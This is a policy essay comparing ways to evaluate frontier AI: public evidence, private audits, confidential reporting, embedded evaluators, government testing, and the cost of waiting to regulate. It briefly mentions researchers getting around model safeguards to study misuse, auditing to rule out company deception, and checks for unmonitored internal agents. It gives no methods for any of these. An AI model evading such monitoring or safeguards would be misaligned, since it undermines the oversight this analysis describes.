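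People affected by a decision can also challenge public evidence. If a regulator delays a company's model or tells a hospital that the model is safe, the company or hospital can't dispute the regulator's reasons without being able to read them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

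Readers who rely on public evidence still need to check whether a published score supports the claim based on it. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give policymakers three questions to ask: what is the claim, what did the test measure, and do the two match? They find that people often use the science benchmark GPQA to support inflated claims about reasoning. A score of 85% on GPQA Diamond shows that a model can pick the right answers to hard questions in three sciences, but not that it can reason like a scientist. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading safety evaluations as critically as any other scientific experiment. Readers can do this only if they can see how the test worked.

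Governments and companies can also increase the amount of public evidence. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reviewed seven major AI companies' policies on outside research and proposed changes that would let more people take part. Researchers who study misuse often have to get around a model's safeguards, so they may break the developer's terms of service and lose their accounts. A *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish good-faith research, would remove that risk without giving anyone special access.

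The main weakness of this position is that, even with a safe harbour, outsiders can't test a model that the company hasn't released or read a result that it has chosen not to publish.

### The case for privileged access

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that transparency alone isn't enough for people to judge how far to trust a frontier developer. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential, and interpreting them often takes an expert. Published material also rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

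The paper proposes that private auditors, like those who check company accounts, examine confidential material and publish their conclusions. They could review training processes and records of safety decisions, and interview staff. They would assess the whole company, because a model can cause harm through internal use or theft even if the company never releases it to the public.

The paper describes four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 is the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

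An audit can also go out of date within days. The paper therefore recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, a finding that a model can't reach the internet should lapse on the day the company gives the model a browser.

Auditors might go easy on a company that pays them. The paper suggests that auditors disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and look urgently for other ways to get paid. It also calls for a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

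*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes that developers report confidentially. Governments would receive everything, including details of current and planned training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive only the information about risks, incidents and safeguards. A developer that didn't contribute would receive nothing, which would give each company a reason to join.

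Such a system could collect reports of *near misses*, failures that almost caused harm. Companies rarely want to publicise these, but their competitors could learn from them. The division between recipients would be hard to apply, though, because, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge, a new method for making a model behave well is both a safety measure and a commercially valuable capability. Confidential reports also depend on the developer's honesty unless someone checks them, which is one reason to combine them with audits.

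Some evaluators want to work inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version before release couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to do such work itself, but the point about timing still holds.

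A founder of the US government's 2023 AI safety effort agrees, writing in Tech Policy Press that the effort's main mistake was "placement". The founder says it needed teams inside and alongside the leading companies but had neither the money nor the access.

### What governments now add to public material

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking cyber capabilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026)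 calls this the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

The order's access period applies to models that a company plans to release, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months without sharing it. The order provides for talks on whether a model under development meets the threshold, but the America First Policy Institute finds it unclear whether these talks would include testing. The institute also points out that the government can't see what some developers are building, such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model.

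The institute offers three ways to close this gap:

- Extend the voluntary framework to undisclosed models.
- Require leading companies to give the government access to them.
- Have companies report on them regularly, for example every month, with benchmark scores and the computing power they use.

Monthly reports seem the best start, because they would be cheap and keep the government's information fairly current. The institute would base disclosure on the order's classified benchmarks, but those cover only hacking. A model that was much better at biology but no better at hacking might therefore go unreported until the government built the similar biology tests that the institute recommends.

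The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI under agreements with the companies. The Next Web reports that the companies can withdraw at any time and that CAISI has no power to delay or block a release.

In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary, one-page document that includes internal controls and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a later meeting, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. Reuters lists no date for publishing the auditors' findings.

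Europe relies more on confidential reports. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a detailed report on each of their most powerful models by the time they put it on the EU market. They publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, deals more directly with internal use by requiring large developers to regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

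The proposed FRONTIER Act would have outside experts judge whether companies' safety plans keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill would also create a market for independent verification, drawing in engineers, auditors and eventually insurers.

### Is access the same as evidence?

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up the main objection to relying on privileged access. An evaluator may work inside the company but see only what its staff choose to show, or may find a serious problem but be unable to publish it. In both cases the public learns that someone had access, but not whether the model is safe.

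More access also doesn't fix a weak test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results apply much beyond a test's specific settings. Someone with an employee's access can run a simulated attack many more times, but that won't make the simulation more like a real company's network.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what would make evaluations inside companies credible. Evaluators should control what they write and disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. Their organisations shouldn't have other significant business with the companies, a condition that Accenture's work for Anthropic might not meet. The letter also calls for each company to admit several evaluation organisations and encourage them to say where they disagree. GovAI's *Embedded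 Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

The companies have fallen short of their promises. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements don't fulfil Altman's pledge.

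Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators turn their access into evidence by verifying or disproving specific safety claims and publishing the results. If a company claims that it monitors all its internal AI agents, an evaluator who checks 200 and finds three unmonitored has disproved the claim, and readers can understand why.

Government tests can be just as hard to assess. In *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, Whitford (2026) reported in July that technology companies and policy groups were worried about the government's lack of openness, and that its civilian and intelligence agencies didn't seem to be coordinating. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the White House announced a month later that its voluntary framework under the executive order was ready, but it wouldn't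 disclose what the framework contained, who had seen the contents or when companies would use it.

There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, but secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Readers can allow for the faulty router in AISI's Zero Energy tests because AISI disclosed it. If the NSA's benchmark had a similar fault that the agency's staff missed, no outsider could correct the result. The agencies could reduce this problem by publishing the kind of details that STREAM asks developers to report, and letting outside specialists with security clearance review the tasks.

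*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in private benchmarks. A test in which neither side sees the other's secrets could protect both the questions and the model, but readers would still have to judge whether the questions were good.

### The case against waiting

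*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating can lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers find it easier to study familiar, measurable harms than new ones. Regulators who act only on well-documented harms may therefore overlook more serious risks that are harder to document.

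The paper also warns that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Tobacco companies did this for decades after researchers had linked smoking to cancer. In 1969, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product".

Casper and his co-authors want governments to consider evidence, and they want the first rules to produce more of it. They list 15 goals for such rules, such as registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks. These rules are easier to justify early because they are useful even if the risks turn out to be small.

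The cost of delaying a safety rule depends on how likely the danger is and how well the rule would work. Suppose a rule would cost companies $10 million over the next year and, if the danger is real, prevent $200 million of damage. A government that thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real can expect a year's delay to save companies $10 million but cause $40 million of damage. Waiting is cheaper only if the chance is below 5%.

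When officials don't understand a risk well, they are more likely to choose a rule that doesn't work. If a $10 million rule would prevent only $20 million of damage, waiting is cheaper unless the danger is at least 50% likely. A bad rule can also be hard to repeal. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this choice between acting too early and acting too late an "evidence dilemma".

Delay does more harm when procedures are slow. Suppose a government starts work on a rule when models can complete one-hour cyber tasks, and needs 18 months to bring it into force. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, models would be able to complete tasks of about 14 hours by then. This is a reason to write rules that take effect when models reach a certain capability, rather than rules designed for current models.

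Evidence also achieves little if nobody has to act on it. In Torchbearer Community's summary, its co-founder Gabriel Alfour argues that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone must respond, and that no meaningful regulation yet stops a model because of its test results. The Belfer Center's study supports his concern, since it found no documented, specific response to 86% of the serious findings it examined. A government that invests only in better evaluations may understand the problems more accurately without getting them fixed.

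### Where the positions disagree

The people making these arguments have a lot in common. Casper wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with 47 others, including Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who has also argued for protecting independent research, though co-authors don't necessarily agree with every claim in the paper. Most people on all sides would like more public evidence, better access for outsiders and more incident reporting.

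People disagree about whom to trust and what should happen by default. Suppose a new model's biology tests aren't finished on its planned release date. Someone who puts public evidence first might ask the developer to publish what it has, and would be reluctant to let a regulator block the model for secret reasons. Someone who puts auditors' access first might send them in and accept their verdict even if most details stayed private. Someone who worries most about acting too late might keep the model off the market until the tests are done.

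Some of this disagreement depends on facts that nobody has measured well. The case for privileged access would be stronger if investigators often found that companies had known about serious dangers that public results missed, and weaker if evaluators with that access never published an unwelcome finding. The case for acting early would be weaker if most early rules turned out to be useless or harmful.

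People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can agree in advance on how to respond. For example, a government could decide now that if any model completes a defended version of a cyber range in more than half of its attempts, developers must restrict that capability to approved users. People who expect this to take ten years lose little by agreeing, and the rule would be in place if it happens next year. Both groups would still have to agree on who runs the test and whether the public can see the result.

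### Four decisions, four standards of evidence

The right standard of evidence depends on what happens if it turns out to be wrong.

| Decision | Cost if AI is less capable than believed | Cost if AI is more capable than believed | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General preparedness, such as replacing a hospital's old servers | Money spent earlier than necessary | Attacks that the hospital could have prevented | Public reports from several independent sources |
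| Tracking trends | Plans that are too early or too expensive | Plans that are too late | Comparable scores over time, and some information about undisclosed models |
| Approving one release | A delay to a useful product | Public access to a dangerous tool, possibly for good | Outside tests of the exact version, with and without safeguards |
| Ruling out a severe capability | Unnecessary safeguards and refusals | Possibly mass casualties | Deep access, strong elicitation and several different kinds of test |

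A hospital can often decide using public evidence because a more precise estimate wouldn't change its decision. Suppose new servers cost £300,000 and a successful attack would cost £5 million. The servers are worth buying if they reduce the chance of such an attack by more than 6 percentage points. If a careful reading of public reports supports an estimate of 10 to 30 points, the hospital should buy them. A secret briefing that narrowed the range to 18–22 points wouldn't change that. New servers also protect against attackers who don't use AI, so they would still be useful if AI models are weaker than they seem.

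Someone tracking trends can tolerate constant errors. If every published score is 3 points too high, the measured rate of progress is still right. Changes in the test are a much bigger problem, because a better harness can be mistaken for a better model. Public scores also can't show whether undisclosed models are pulling further ahead, so regular reports from the companies would help too.

Even if published scores are reliable on average, they may be wrong for a particular model. A regulator deciding on a release therefore needs results for the exact version the public will get, from testers who had enough time. It should also ask how easily the company could reverse the release. Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from all users in June 2026, but no developer can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. An open-weight release therefore needs stronger evidence beforehand,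 unless equally capable models are already available to download.

Ruling out a severe capability is the hardest of the four. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and that testers with excellent access would detect this ability 90% of the time if it existed and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 1.1%. A second, independent test of the same quality would reduce it to about 0.1%. But if both teams used the same weak harness, the second result might add almost nothing.

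Even a 1% chance may be too high when the possible harm is so large, so a developer may have to act as if the model has the ability. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. If the safeguards were unnecessary, the main downsides were extra work for Anthropic and some refused requests from legitimate biologists.
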